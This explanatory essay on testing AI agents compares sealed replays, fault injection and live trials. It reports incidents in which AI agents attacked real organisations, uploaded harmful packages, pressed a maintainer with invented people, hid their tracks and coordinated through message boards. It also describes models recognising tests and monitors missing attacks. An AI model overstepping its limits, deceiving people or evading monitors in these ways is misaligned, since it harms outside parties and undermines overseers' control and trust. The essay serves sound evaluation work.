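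OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages from other agents. The figures support the claim about impossible tasks. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. But the separate events were not so rare. During training in May, agents had already left one another notes in the same service and used it to reach the internet. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the hacking test and let the test continue. The records contained these warnings weeks before the attack.

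Anthropic describes four incidents across seven runs of tests built by the same outside partner. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to the public library that most Python software is installed from, and 15 outside systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the test's fictional target.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, which involved six runs. That rate, about one run in 23,500, combines how often a model met such a situation with how often it then attacked. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, so the behaviour was common once the model was in this rare situation. Running the model thousands more times in a correctly sealed test would not have revealed this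 behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests gave no warning. It had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its limits.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also broke the rules when the instructions were complete. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, adds that the instructions put several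 systems out of bounds.

AISI tested Mythos 5 in 43 runs, and nine of them were among the 10 with recorded incidents. The five models with no recorded incident had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. With no failures in nine runs, the upper bound on a model's failure rate is 28%, so the lack of incidents is very weak evidence that those models are safer.

Google has a similar case, but there is less public evidence for it. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, found no technical report from the company and relied on its press statements. In a test in May, Gemini reached three real organisations through an unintended connection, and Google said the model stopped each time.

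AISI ran its September test of GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation, so no real maintainer could be a target. It found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A simulation can therefore measure this behaviour without a live connection, provided it can respond to the agent's attempts.

### What a sealed replay would have shown

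A sealed replay answers every request from stored responses and has no route to a live system. It would have prevented the harm in all of these cases, but only if the isolation worked. OpenAI thought it had isolated its agents, and Anthropic wrongly told the models in their instructions that they were offline. Raftari argues that testers should verify the boundary while the agent is running.

A sealed replay would also have shown how the behaviour began. The recording would have contained no response to the agent's attempt to submit code to a public project, so a replay that stops at unmatched requests would have ended there, with the attempt in its log. But the tester would not have learned what the agent would do when the maintainer objected. In AISI's test, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

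A replay would probably have shown no cooperation between agents. One agent in AISI's test left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and OpenAI's agents built their message board during the test. A well-run replay resets the environment before each run. This makes the runs independent, as the arithmetic above requires, but it deletes anything that earlier agents left behind.

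The recordings were more useful after the incidents, when Anthropic resampled its transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence the models saw. Its internal research model had originally stopped attacking once it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the resampled runs, so Anthropic concludes that the original stop may have been lucky. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5's behaviour hardly changed when they made the environment look more real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

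On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate follow-up studies of the July test. AISI (2026) examined why Mythos 5 had attacked the software project. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* explains that the researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, edited to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The attack rate did not fall. This differs from Anthropic's earlier finding that unambiguous evidence stopped the same model, but the two teams edited records of different incidents, so a result from one altered recording may not hold for another.

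Anthropic's follow-up started four models from the same point in the July transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs and the three other models in 0% to 13%. All four models were continuing a history that Mythos 5 had written, so the comparison does not show how often the others would have reached that point by themselves, or what they would have done in situations they had created.

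Another difficulty is that models in these replays often say, correctly, that their surroundings are simulated. Newer Claude models took harmful actions in about 30% of the recreated Mythos 5 runs, always after saying this, and Anthropic is cautious about what the figure means for the real world. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the technical report on AISI's follow-up, recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Their advice seems right for Mythos 5, because it made the same excuse, that its surroundings were simulated, on the real internet. No comparable real incident is known for the newer models, so their 30% rate is harder to interpret.

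The software around the model also affects the rate. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the hacking test can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the software and instructions used for customers. A replay would then greatly overstate the danger in ordinary use if it ran with the test software, and understate the danger to anyone running the test if it ran with the customer software.

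Stored transcripts work well for testing monitors, the programs that watch an agent for dangerous actions. A monitor that only reads does not change the agent's actions, so the recording stays valid up to the first action the monitor would have blocked. OpenAI's review program would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run it checked. Anthropic's new blocking monitors also caught the behaviour reliably. But another Anthropic monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

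### A car that recognised its test

An older case shows how a system can pass a scripted test every time and behave differently outside it. For the official US emissions test, a laboratory puts a car on rollers and drives it through a published schedule of speeds. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised this test. According to the agency's notice, the software detected the test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The car ran its full emissions controls when these matched the test and reduced them on the road.

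Engineers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in a 2014 study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. They drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit on the rollers. The third car, made by another company, generally stayed within the limit on the road, so the road test was not simply too harsh. Traffic, hills and weather made the road measurements less repeatable than laboratory ones, but could not explain a difference this large.

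Repeating the laboratory test 1,000 times would have given 1,000 passes, because the schedule triggered the good behaviour. Volkswagen wrote its software to recognise the test, whereas a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In both cases, the tester needs some measurements under conditions that the system cannot identify as a test.

### Putting the missing variation back

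Testers can restore some of what a recording loses, but no single method restores all of it:

| Remedy | Loss it addresses | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Injecting faults | Rare events of a known kind | Faults that nobody thought of |
| Generating variants | Rare combinations, and some situations created by the new agent | Anything outside the generator's rules |
| Testing more near-misses | Rare events close to recorded ones | Events unlike any recorded one |
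| Altering recordings | Rare situations and known changes in the world | Unforeseen changes, and later responses to the agent |
| Small live trials | Situations created by the new agent, recent changes, some adaptation | Very rare events |

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose, such as making the payment service charge a customer twice. It helps because the failure rate due to a fault is a product:

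$$P(\text{fault and failure})=P(\text{fault})\times P(\text{failure}\mid\text{fault})$$

If the fault occurs once in 10,000 refunds, the shop would have to record about 30,000 refunds for a 95% chance of capturing it at least once. Instead, it can inject the fault into its 50 recordings. If the agent handles all 50 correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate when the fault occurs is 6%, and the upper bound on failures from this fault across all refunds is 6 in a million. The shop still needs to know how often the fault really occurs, perhaps from the payment service's logs, and the injected fault has to resemble the real one.

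*NETARENA* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) combines fault injection with generated tasks for agents that manage computer networks. For repair tasks, its program starts with a healthy network and applies a hidden sequence of faults. The agent must then restore the network, which runs in an emulator and so responds to the agent's actions. The program also checks safety after every step, because an agent can cut off a working connection while restoring the network.

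The main measured benefit is precision. With 100 to 150 tasks, the uncertainty ranges of some agents overlapped by as much as 85%. With thousands of tasks, the overlap disappeared. In one set of 150 tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o seemed about as safe as one based on Qwen2.5-72B, but with 2,000 tasks its safety rate was noticeably lower. At a success rate near 50%, the margin of error falls from about 8 percentage points with 150 tasks to about 2 with 2,000. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents, but the statistical gain does not depend on the model. However, 2,000 variants of a few fault types are still samples from the generator's rules. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that success in the emulator makes an agent ready for deployment, because real networks have hidden dependencies and missing measurements that are hard to reproduce.

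A tester can also choose more recordings in which something nearly went wrong. Suppose that in 1% of refunds, the payment service answered just before the agent would have given up. A random sample of 500 refunds contains about five of these near-misses, and if the agent handles all five correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate in such cases is still 45%. If the shop instead tests 250 near-misses and 250 ordinary refunds and sees no failures, the bound for near-misses falls to 1.2%, but the bound for ordinary refunds rises from 0.6% to 1.2%. To estimate the overall failure rate, the shop must then give the near-misses their true weight of 1%. Removing easy scenes from the driving benchmark NAVSIM had a related benefit, greatly widening the gap in scores between a human driver and a car that kept its speed and direction.

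Altering a recording works best when the tester already knows which detail might matter. Anthropic's edits showed that one model responded to hints about authorisation, while another mostly ignored signs of a real target. The shop could change the return period in old cases from 30 days to 60 and check whether the agent applies the new rule. The other details must still fit the new rule, since a customer whose refund was refused on day 40 would have no reason to complain under it.

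A small live trial can reveal surprises that nobody knew to script or inject. The Volkswagen measurements did so, as did the live run on Puffer that contradicted the replay result for a new video controller. AISI's July test also revealed behaviour AISI had not anticipated, but it showed why such trials need close monitoring. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and general security monitoring, which AISI had not designed for the test, did not flag them until 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI is now adding tighter network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task has a permitted solution.

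The shop could let the new version handle 1% of refunds, cap the amount it can pay, and have an employee review each payment. After 300 refunds without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 1%, so the trial would be much better at finding common problems than at ruling out rare ones. It would also tend to understate how much customers would adapt, because few will learn to exploit an agent they have only a 1% chance of meeting.
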